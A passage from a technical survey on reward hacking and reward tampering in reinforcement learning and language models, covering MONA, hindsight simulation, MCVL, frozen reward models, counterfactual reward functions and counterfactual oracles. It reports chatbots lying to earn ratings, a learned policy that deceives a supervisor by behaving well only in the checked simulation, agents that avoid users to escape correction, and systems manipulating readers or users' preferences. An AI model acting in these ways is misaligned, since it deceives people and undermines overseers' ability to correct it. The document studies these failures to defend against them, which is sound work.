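Hindsight helps evaluators judge only the results it reveals. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The RLHS chatbot recommended a suitable model for $950 without mentioning another suitable one for $770. The customer learned that the dishwasher had adjustable racks, but not that it cost $180 more than necessary. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of partial hindsight can still encourage a chatbot to withhold information.

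### Foresight or hindsight?

Farquhar and colleagues warn against showing evaluators the outcome, while Liang and colleagues recommend it. Their experiments are consistent because they corrupt different parts of the process. In the loan task, the outcome-based reward favours using nationality, so an evaluator who relies on it will approve of the hack. In the shop, the outcome is reliable, but the chatbot can manipulate the customer's expectations.

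Suppose the shop's chatbot also sends the follow-up message that tells customers whether their television has the right resolution. If customers rate the chatbot after reading that message, it can get a high rating by lying during the sale and again in the message. Rating in hindsight then rewards the first lie through a later event that the chatbot controls. An overseer with the product list could have rejected the first lie immediately. The raters in the shop lacked this list, so their mistakes came partly from missing information and not only from judging too early. This supports Farquhar and colleagues, who would keep the forecasts and use other methods to help overseers spot deception within a single step.

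That solution works only if the overseer can get the missing information. No list shows how a user will feel about a career change in two years, and even an honest forecast may be badly wrong. Simulated outcomes are most attractive in such cases. Liang and colleagues note that a simulator can generate the outcome without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot's claims can't change whether the television has the right resolution. The conversation affects the outcome only through what the customer decides to buy.

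But simulation requires a world model, which brings accuracy problems that *MONA* avoids. In the shop, the simulator only had to report whether a product had a certain feature. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Predicting how a career change will affect someone's life is much harder. Errors that don't depend on the conversation can also create bad incentives. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand always meets the requirement, the chatbot is rewarded for steering customers towards it.

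The simulation may also have to be long. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping the simulation after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ), if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, bringing this bound below 0.1 requires almost 700 steps. The proof assumes that the simulated steps are accurate.

Even the short simulations added to the computation needed for training. Generating all the comparisons took more than two days, and running the 70-billion-parameter judge required four 48-gigabyte graphics processors. Training the chatbot took one to two days on a single processor.

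### Learned overseers and longer tasks

A designer who needs millions of forecasts will probably have to train a model to make them. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox by training two simple classifiers on sampled episodes. One predicted the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it would lead to hacking. Approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. Its average true return was −0.363, whereas an agent that did nothing for the full 50 steps would get −0.5.

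An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each configuration once. He notes that longer training could lead either to competent behaviour or to renewed hacking. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from. *MONA* is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack, so a designer could not label such examples.

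Tests on longer language-model tasks have been difficult to set up. Farquhar and colleagues also built a series of auctions in which two agents could earn more by secretly taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried several signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.01 or 0.0001 to show how much they could afford. But they settled into ordinary competitive bidding under both training methods, so there was no lasting hack for *MONA* to prevent. The researchers had tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work. In the online discussion, they said that this had probably become easier but that the core team had moved on to other work.

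## Can an agent be trained on its current reward function with imperfect models?

*MONA* relies on an overseer's foresight. With current-reward-function optimisation, the agent makes its own long-term plans and scores them with its present reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for Gödel machines, theoretical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the predicted states, θ₀ for the present reward parameters, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the later ones. An ordinary agent maximises

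reward(s₁; θ₁) + reward(s₂; θ₂) + …

whereas a current-reward-function agent maximises

reward(s₁; θ₀) + reward(s₂; θ₀) + …

The agent's actions can't affect θ₀, so tampering with the parameters adds nothing to a plan's score. But the score is only as good as the predicted states and the reward function, and the agent usually has to learn a model of both.

### Planning for a change of goal

If the user corrects the reward parameters, the agent will pursue a different goal. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *time inconsistency* (TI) and describe two kinds of agent that handle it differently.

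A *TI-considering* agent predicts how its reward function will change and how that will affect its own later actions. It plans backwards:

1. For the last decision, it finds the best action in every possible state under every possible setting of the reward parameters.
2. For the decision before that, it predicts what each action would lead to, given the later choices it has just worked out. It scores the result with the parameters in force at the earlier decision.
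3. It repeats this until it reaches the present.

The grid has two parameters with two values each, so this takes four times as many calculations as planning over states alone. With 20 such parameters, it would take about a million times as many. The agent also has to predict when and how people will change the parameters.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though its current reward function will guide all its later actions. It only has to predict states, so an ordinary planning method is enough.

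In the grid, the program initially rewards rocks. A TI-considering agent avoids the user, because after a correction it would gather diamonds, which the current parameters do not reward. It avoids the parameter tiles for the same reason and keeps gathering rocks. A TI-ignoring agent does not account for the correction, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

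These results depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook:

| Assumption about the reward function | Example of a failure | Which agent needs it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not directly affect the rest of the world | Other agents inspect it before deciding whether to cooperate | Both |
| It scores future states, not future reward parameters | It gives a bonus for having a certain reward function later | Both |
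| It carries no information about how the world will develop | The user's reaction to a change reveals something useful | TI-considering |

If the assumptions hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible incentive regarding its reward function is to preserve it, and a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence it.

### Which standard algorithms ignore later changes?

Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa, a standard algorithm, may naturally be TI-considering, while Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) provides part of the evidence. It studies what agents learn when something, such as a supervisor, overrides their chosen actions. A new reward function has a similar effect because the agent's later actions no longer follow its present plan.

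Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value towards

reward + γ × (highest estimated value of any action in the next state)

Q-learning uses the highest value among the possible next actions. This assumes that the agent will be free to take the best one, so Q-learning ignores overrides. Sarsa instead uses the value of a single next action. *Virtual Sarsa* samples that action from the agent's own policy, so it ignores overrides too. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that actually occurred, so it learns to avoid situations in which harmful overrides are likely. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, take overrides fully into account. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) makes the same distinction for changes of policy, where Sarsa needs a corrective reward to learn the right values but Q-learning does not.

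Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a task that the agent can do in simulation or in reality. Completing the task pays 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function pays 1 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor ends the episode with a reward of −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs:

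| Algorithm | Choice | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

Evolution strategies found a policy that deceives the supervisor. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because they make the flaw obvious. Ignoring overrides can also do harm. In two further tasks, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone but drank whisky that made their later actions partly random.

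Q-learning, however, learns from the rewards it receives, so if tampering raises later rewards, it learns to tamper. It is therefore not a current-reward-function optimiser. To prevent tampering, the designer also has to score later states with the current reward function.

### Checking surprises with two training runs

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents the first practical version for standard value-based algorithms, such as Q-learning. These algorithms store *transitions*, each made up of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and train on random samples of them. The method, MCVL, treats each new transition as a possible change to the agent's goal.

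The agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function, which predicts the return from that point onwards. A check works as follows:

1. The program compares the reward in the new transition with the reward model's prediction. If the two nearly agree, it stores the transition without checking further.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy has the new transition in every batch of training data, and the other never has it.
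3. It runs both of the resulting policies in a model of the environment, from the same starting states and with the same random seeds.
4. It scores each run by adding up the predicted rewards for n steps and then adding the predicted value of the last state and action, all suitably discounted. The reward model and value function stay frozen during the check.
5. It stores the transition if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other copy. Otherwise, it discards the transition and starts a new episode.

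In the Box Moving test task, the agent should move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives an unintended reward of 5. A copy trained on that reward keeps returning to the cell and moves the box down. The frozen reward model has not learned about the extra reward, so this copy gets the lower score and the agent discards the transition. When the researchers moved the extra reward to the top, where collecting it did not interfere with the task, MCVL accepted every transition.

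MCVL resembles a TI-considering agent because it predicts how learning would change later behaviour and scores the result with its current reward model. It could therefore reject a genuine correction. If a user changed the reward function to favour diamonds instead of rocks, a copy of the agent trained on the new rewards would gather diamonds and get a low score from the old reward model. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated estimator can entrench bad preferences.

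#### The cost of a check

At the default gridworld settings, each of the two copies trains for 5,000 updates and then runs 20 times for 30 steps, so one check takes 10,000 updates and 1,200 simulated steps. The main phase of training also takes 10,000 updates, one for each of its 10,000 steps. Checks are still practical because the networks are tiny, with two layers of 128 units, and because most transitions don't trigger a check.

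On three simulated robots, the average training time rose from 75 to 135 minutes (1.8 times as long) for Reacher, an arm; from 68 to 206 minutes (3.0 times) for Ant, a four-legged robot; and from 65 to 272 minutes (4.2 times) for HalfCheetah, a two-legged one. The slowdowns differ mainly because surprising rewards are more common in some tasks than in others. Each HalfCheetah check takes 20,000 updates. If an update took as long as an ordinary training step, the extra 207 minutes would allow at most about 160 checks in a million steps.

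#### What the tests found

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on seven tasks (four gridworlds and the three robots) with ten random seeds each. Every task could be hacked. For example, the Reacher arm could earn an extra reward of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 frames. The ordinary algorithms learned the hacks, but MCVL performed about as well as an "oracle" agent trained on the intended reward. On the robot tasks, it did much better than a policy that stopped learning after pretraining, so the checks still let the agent improve.

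These results depend on initial data without hacks, from which the reward model learns what normal rewards look like. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this data in versions of the tasks with the hack removed, which requires the designer to know what the hack is. For the robots, random movements were enough because they were unlikely to trigger the hack. Without such data, MCVL did no better than the ordinary algorithm in Box Moving, but 300 steps of pretraining were enough for all ten seeds.

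Several simpler versions worked less well. Comparing the agent before and after a single update was unreliable because one update barely changes its behaviour. By the time the behaviour does change, the reward model and value function already favour the hack. Discarding every surprising transition threw away useful information. In early tests, the researchers trained only one copy and compared it with the current agent, but the copy sometimes did better just because it had trained for longer. Short simulated runs could also score a hacking policy that stood still above a good policy that had to cross low-reward states first.

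MCVL became less reliable when the environment differed from the initial data. In the Absent Supervisor task, the agent observes the penalty for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. When the researchers showed ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change, the reward model's predictions became inaccurate and MCVL detected hacks less consistently. Removing two walls after pretraining also made MCVL less reliable.

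### How large a loss can a check miss?

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the accuracy of the frozen estimator. Suppose its score for each copy is within ε of that copy's true return, and learning from the new transition would lower the true return by D.

As with the overseer's forecasts in *MONA*, the estimator could overrate one option by ε and underrate the other by ε, which would hide a difference of up to 2ε. MCVL is therefore certain to reject the transition if D exceeds 2ε.

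To find ε, suppose that the simulated steps are exact, each predicted reward is wrong by at most e_R, and the predicted value at the end is wrong by at most e_Q. The reward errors add up over n discounted steps, and the value error counts once, discounted by γⁿ:

ε = e_R × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × e_Q

For example, with a discount factor γ of 0.95, 30 steps, a reward error of 0.01 and a value error of 0.5, the two terms are 0.157 and 0.107, so ε is about 0.264. MCVL is certain to refuse a harmful transition only if the transition lowers the return by more than about 0.53. Rewards in the gridworlds range from −1 to 1, so the highest possible return is 20, and a loss of 0.53 equals losing about 0.026 at every step. MCVL may also refuse a transition that would raise the return by up to 0.53.

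Longer simulated runs depend less on the value function. In this example, the threshold is 0.76 with 10 steps and 0.40 with 100. Errors in the predicted rewards keep it from falling below 0.40. If the reward error is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the threshold at 30 steps rises to 3.4. With a learned transition model, prediction errors also build up over the simulated run, as the simulation lemma describes.

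The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because the same estimator scores both copies and some of its errors cancel. But e_R is the largest difference from the *intended* reward in any state, and the designer can't measure it without knowing the intended reward in every state. The difference is likely to be largest in the states that a hack leads to, because those states are deliberately left out of the initial data. The guarantee also applies to only one transition at a time, so losses too small to detect could accumulate.

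### Where do the predicted states come from?

The experiments provide little evidence about how well MCVL works with learned transition models. Only Box Moving was tested with one, a small network trained on 50 episodes of random behaviour. Five of the other six tasks used the true dynamics. MCVL still matched the oracle in Box Moving with the learned model. Both copies run in the same model, so the model only has to rank them correctly, but this is much easier in a small grid than in a complex environment.

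The remaining task was Tomato Watering, in which a bucket makes every tomato look watered to the agent. MCVL only prevented hacking when the researchers supplied a transition model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition. If the model counted tomatoes as watered whenever they looked watered, the hacking policy would appear to water every tomato, and freezing the reward function would not help because the agent could still corrupt the function's input.

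Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 solution, which calculates rewards from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that predicts the world well should know that a bucket does not water tomatoes. But the reward function then depends on how those beliefs are stored, and the format can change when the world model learns. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the world is in the first of two states. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so the same reward function would encourage opposite behaviour. The agent would therefore have to score its plans using its current world model as well as its current reward function.

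### Is a frozen reward model enough?

Most of MCVL's overhead comes from its checks, so Opryshko and colleagues also tried a version without them. They trained a reward model on the initial data, froze it, and trained the agent on the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. A hack that changed only the observed reward could no longer affect training.

This matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. But in Absent Supervisor the reward model was wrong and performance collapsed, with nine of the ten seeds doing worse than the worst oracle run. True performance also fell in Tomato Watering, though that comparison was unfair because only MCVL had the special transition model. In one of the ten Ant runs, the policy exploited the frozen model's errors so heavily that its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. The evidence that the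 checks themselves help is therefore strong in only one task, and in the others most of the benefit came from a good reward model.

Developers often train language models in much the same way, using a fixed reward model that has learned from people's preferences. The language model can't tamper with a fixed reward model, but it can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training almost always raises the score the reward model gives, but true quality improves only for a while and then often declines. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that it persists across different training methods and when a system picks the highest-scoring of several answers.

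Larger models have not removed the problem. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks. The reward model's score kept rising in both, but scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell:

| Task | Best score, reward model only | Final score, reward model only | Final score with penalties |
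|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

By the end of training on the reward model alone, about 60% of the counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic". The last column is for the paper's own method, in which a second language model checks for such patterns every five steps and writes penalties for them. A third model applies the penalties to every response.

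Designers can also update the reward model during training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated retraining reduced over-optimisation, though the gains began to level off after three rounds. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adapts the reward model continually, using the policy's internal states. But reward hacking still occurred when Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad behaviours they had found.

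Retraining in rounds resembles the TI-ignoring approach if each round optimises only the current reward model and does not reward the policy for influencing the next one. The policy has no incentive to influence the next reward model, but may still do so by accident if its answers become training data. This happened in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, where a habit of mentioning "AI" spread through the reward model. Freezing the reward model would prevent this influence but would not fix its existing errors.

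### What would the checks take for a large model?

Baldo and colleagues' training run generated 102,400 responses. If 1% of them triggered an MCVL check, and each check took as many updates as the whole run, as it does in the gridworlds, the checks would take about 1,000 times as much computation as the training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts one reinforcement learning run at hundreds of GPU-hours. At 300 GPU-hours per run, the checks would take about 300,000 GPU-hours.

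A designer could save computation by checking groups of responses together, but a rejected group might contain many good ones. A designer could also penalise the policy for moving too far from a trusted one. Opryshko and colleagues tested whether such a penalty could favour the oracle policy over both the hacking policy and the original safe one. In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty strength achieved this for any of the ten seeds, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the improvement.

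#### Estimating the effect of one example

Several methods estimate a training example's effect without retraining the agent. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) compares gradients to check whether an example pushes the model's parameters in a direction that increases return. This takes little computation but covers only the current round of training. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang et al., 2026) extends the estimate over several rounds. It starts with the small change in the parameters that leaving out one example would cause, then calculates how each later update would enlarge or shrink that change.

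On two simulated robots, the resulting estimates correlated at 0.19 and 0.22 with the measured effects of retraining without groups of examples. A simpler gradient comparison achieved 0.06 and 0.14. Filtering out the examples with the worst estimates reduced the data needed to reach a given performance by an average of 43% across six tasks. It also more than tripled the speed of training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text.

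A correlation of about 0.2 can improve training on average, but it is too low to tell reliably whether a given example will lead to hacking. The method also measures the effect on the observed reward, so it could rate a hack as especially useful. To replace MCVL's checks, it would have to measure the effect on the return predicted by a frozen reward model instead.

#### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

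Wang and colleagues evaluate a whole change to the reward model at once. They sample 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. For any feature of a response, such as its length, the forecast is

change in the feature ≈ κ × average over prompts of Cov(feature, new score − old score)

where κ depends on how long training continues. If longer answers gain more from the new scores than shorter answers to the same prompt, the formula predicts that answers will get longer. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the forecasts explained 82% of the changes in formatting and length after 200 steps.

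The same formula shows why an agent should not use its current reward model to judge changes to that model. If the feature is the old score itself, the covariance is Cov(old score, new score) − Var(old score), which cannot be positive when both scores have the same spread. For example, if both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, it is −0.2. Even a real improvement therefore looks like a loss when judged by the old reward model. Designers need some other standard, such as the stronger reward models that Wang and colleagues used to estimate true quality.

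Those stronger models can also audit training by scoring a sample of the responses. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that frequent audits with mild penalties improved quality, while rare audits with severe penalties barely affected it, even though the expected penalty was the same.

Forecasts of quality are less reliable than forecasts of features. Wang and colleagues used their formula to predict how six artificial changes to the reward model would rank by their effect on the gap between its score and the stronger models' scores. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the results after 20 to 30 steps, but −0.77 after 160 to 200. Three realistic upgrades to the reward model kept their predicted order throughout. The reversal seems related to how far the policy moves during training, so Wang and colleagues recommend tracking that distance and repeating the forecast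 at a later checkpoint.

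## Can the reward come from a world without the agent's influence?

An agent that plans with its current reward function acts on that function's mistakes until somebody corrects them. A counterfactual reward function is the one the user would have set if the agent had followed a default policy, so the agent can plan for corrections but gains nothing by influencing them.

### Counting the loops

Everitt and colleagues give pseudocode for such an agent. Before each action, it goes through these steps for every policy it might follow:

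1. **Predict the future.** Sample the states that would follow, along with the user's updates to the reward function.
2. **Infer what the user wants.** Use Bayes' rule to find how probable each possible intention is, given the past and predicted updates, and sample one.
3. **Simulate the default world.** Go back to the first state of the episode, with a user who has the same intention, and sample the reward functions this user would have set under the default policy.
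4. **Score the real states.** Apply the reward functions from step 3 to the states from step 1 and add up the rewards.

One pass gives a noisy score, so the agent should average the scores from many passes. It then takes the first action of the best policy and repeats the process.

Suppose there are 100 candidate policies, 100 passes for each, 10 possible intentions and 50 states in an episode. Each pass simulates 49 steps of the real world and 49 of the default world, and calculates the probability of 49 steps under each of the 10 intentions. The agent therefore uses the model 588 times per pass, or about 5.9 million times before its first action. An ordinary planner would use it 490,000 times.

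The default world depends on the user's intention but not on the policy under evaluation, so a designer could run 100 simulations for each intention and reuse them for every policy. This would save less than 8% of the work, because most of it is in step 2. A reward function with 20 two-valued parameters would have about a million possible intentions instead of 10. The pseudocode also loops over every possible policy. An agent with a choice of four moves in each of 20 positions has about a trillion policies, so a real system would have to search selectively.

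Everitt and colleagues say only that such methods "can be computationally expensive" and leave practical algorithms to later work. Their step 3 keeps the starting state and the user's intention but resamples all other chance events. This is one of the untestable ways of pairing two worlds discussed earlier.

### Uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the property that this calculation aims for. Write h for everything the agent has done and observed, μ for a possible environment and R for a reward function. A learning process turns each history into probabilities for the reward functions, P(R | h). It is *uninfluenceable* if there is a fixed rule P(R | μ) such that

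P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The right reward function is then a fact about the environment, and the agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in.

In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor depending on what a parent advises. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. If the parents always agree, the child learns the same answer from either one and can't influence it by choosing whom to ask. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing the parent. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*.

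A process can also be influenceable without being riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for white and black. Each still has a probability of one half, so the program has not made either more likely. But it now gets a reward for losing, which is much easier.

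Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by asking what it would have concluded under a default policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

This sum runs over all histories. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but that message contains no information about what would otherwise have been there.

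They tested the construction in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father nearby and the mother further away. Each move costs 0.1. The default policy walks to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table shows the expected reward by that standard:

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
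| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother would say, but the ordinary agent still has to go and ask her because only a real answer changes its reward function. In the second case, the ordinary agent avoids both parents and takes the money, since asking would commit it to the stethoscope. In the third case, it asks the father because he is closer.

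The counterfactual agent scores better partly because the default policy defines the correct answer. The experiment shows that the construction removes the incentive to rig the answer, but the designer must still decide whether the mother is the right person to ask. The grid also has only four possible environments. In a larger problem with two possible observations per step, a fixed policy could lead to about 10¹⁵ histories in 50 steps, so a designer would have to sample them. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

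### Inferring intentions directly

An agent can also do without the default world and treat everything the user does as evidence about one fixed, intended reward function. The agent can't change what the user intended, so its only incentive is to obtain more informative evidence. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. By Bayes' rule,

P(intention | behaviour) ∝ P(intention) × P(behaviour | intention)

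Nobody observes intentions, so the designer can't estimate from data how behaviour depends on them and has to assume the last term. A common assumption is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they choose each option with probability proportional to e^(β × its reward), where β measures how reliably they choose well.

Suppose a reader opens politics articles 88% of the time and sport articles 12% of the time. With β at 2, the agent will infer that politics is worth 1 more to this reader than sport. But a reader who prefers sport and usually opens whatever is at the top of the page could produce the same clicks, and collecting more clicks won't show which explanation is right. The assumption that the reader chooses rationally is even less reliable for behaviour that the agent has tampered with, which need not be rational at all.

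Direct learning doesn't avoid the computation either, because a direct learner has to work out what it would learn along every future it simulates. Everitt and colleagues point out that inferring the most likely intention from the data so far and planning with that produces a TI-ignoring agent instead.

They argue that counterfactual reward functions avoid having to assume how behaviour reflects intentions, because the agent only has to predict which reward functions users set, and it can observe those. Step 2 of their pseudocode does infer an intention, but mistakes there should do less harm because the inferred intention is used only to predict updates, and designers can compare those predictions with the updates they observe in the actual world.

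### Answers that nobody reads

One design needs no model of the user or the world. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. A prediction can come true because people believe it, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy can get more reward by manipulating its readers.

Their *counterfactual oracle* earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer. In a few randomly chosen episodes, the system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction automatically. In all other episodes, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone sees what it wrote. If F is the true value and o the answer, the reward is

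I × −(F − o)²

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The best answer is the average value of F in episodes where nobody reads the prediction. Chance decides which episodes those are, so they form a randomised experiment.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the prediction was published, a company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, and the company made 7.8 once that prediction was published. By the same rule, an oracle trained on published predictions would settle on 10.5, because the company would then make 10.5.

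Only episodes in which the answer is hidden produce training labels. If that is 1% of episodes, each label requires 100 episodes on average, and 5,000 labels require 500,000. Each label also has to wait for the predicted event, so a prediction of a share price three months from now takes three months to label. Asking 50 questions per episode reduces the requirement to two episodes per label. Designers could also hide every answer during initial training, when nobody needs the answers yet, so that every episode produces labels.

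The design suits questions if a machine can check the outcome and the outcome occurs whether or not anyone reads the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even in the episodes where the answer is hidden. When one oracle's answer is hidden, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first will then predict a world influenced by the second. The design suits urgent warnings poorly, because 1% of them would never reach anyone.

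Hiding the output doesn't work for actions in the world. A hidden answer has no influence but can still be scored as a prediction. If a robot's commands never reach its motors, there is no result to score, and a recommendation that nobody sees gets no clicks. An oracle could still supply part of a counterfactual reward by predicting the tastes people develop under a default policy, if a random 1% of users received that policy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the agent uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but the agent needs a world model again.

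### Learning how preferences change

For a recommender system, the default world has to include people whose tastes develop without the recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model to predict these changes in taste from logs of what users saw and chose. They used simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences to check the results.

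The researchers had 10,000 sequences of ten choices each and used 7,500 for training. A small transformer estimated each user's current preferences from their history. An assumed formula then turned these estimates into a prediction of the next choice, which the researchers could compare with the actual one. Because preferences never appear in the log, the formula has the same role as the assumption in direct learning. When the researchers made the formula moderately wrong, the estimates stayed nearly as good as those from a method that was given the exact rule for how preferences changed. Worse formulas also predicted choices less accurately, which would give designers some warning that a formula was wrong.

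As the default policy, Carroll and colleagues chose a recommender that shows random content. They called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They then trained one recommender on engagement alone and another on the sum of three scores: engagement under the user's actual preferences, their initial ones and their natural ones. Both trained inside the learned model. The table compares the model's estimates with the true scores:

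| Preferences used for scoring | Engagement only: true | Engagement only: estimated | Sum of scores: true | Sum of scores: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Initial | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Natural | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Total | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The second recommender got 14% less engagement but scored far better on users' initial and natural preferences. The learned model ranked the two correctly, which is what training needs. But it was least accurate for the recommender that influenced users most, and its estimate of that recommender's score on natural preferences had the wrong sign. A designer who used the model to judge whether that recommender was acceptable, rather than which of the two was better, would have got the wrong answer.

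The second recommender also still earned reward for engagement under the preferences it had produced, so the objective discourages influence without removing the incentive.

Estimating each user's natural preferences at every training step could have required many simulations. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by training a network to output the natural preferences without simulating any choices. This was possible because their default policy, a random recommender, shows the same mix of content whatever the user does. A default policy that responds to the user would not allow this shortcut.

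### How faithful are simulated users?

Developers now often use language models to simulate users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. They combined six measures of behaviour, task success and feedback into a score out of 100 for similarity to people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more faithful, and four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

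The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, rated the agent too highly, and quietly changed course when it made a mistake, whereas real people pushed back. Counterfactual reward functions depend on predicting when users will object, so a simulated user who rarely complains will leave a bad reward function in place.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants perform substantially worse with simulators trained on real conversations than with ordinary simulators. According to *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), earlier studies found that simulated users give poor estimates of how well an agent performs and hide differences between demographic groups.

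Checking a simulator is at least becoming easier. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 mini to judge which of two simulated conversations is closer to a real one. The judge agreed with human labels 80.5% of the time when its two scores differed by one point, and 97.4% when they differed by three or more. However, this check requires real conversations for comparison, and none exist from the default world. Zhou and colleagues' test consists of single conversations in which people played an assigned customer role, so it can't show whether a simulator predicts how someone's opinions change over a year.

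### When past influence looks natural

Even a model that fits its data perfectly can get the default world wrong, because the people in the data have already been using the system. Suppose 30% of a site's users preferred politics when they joined and 70% preferred sport. Over a year, the old recommender converted 40% of all users from sport to politics, so 70% now prefer politics. Under a default policy of random articles, nobody's taste would have changed, and the share would still be 30%.

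The designer now simulates that default policy, starting from today's users. Nobody's taste changes in the simulation, so 70% prefer politics throughout, and an agent that matches everyone's present taste scores 1 per article. Its correct score is 0.6, because the converted 40% would still prefer sport if the old recommender had never influenced anyone. An agent that gave everybody their original favourite should score 1 but scores 0.6. Training therefore favours the agent that preserves the old recommender's influence.

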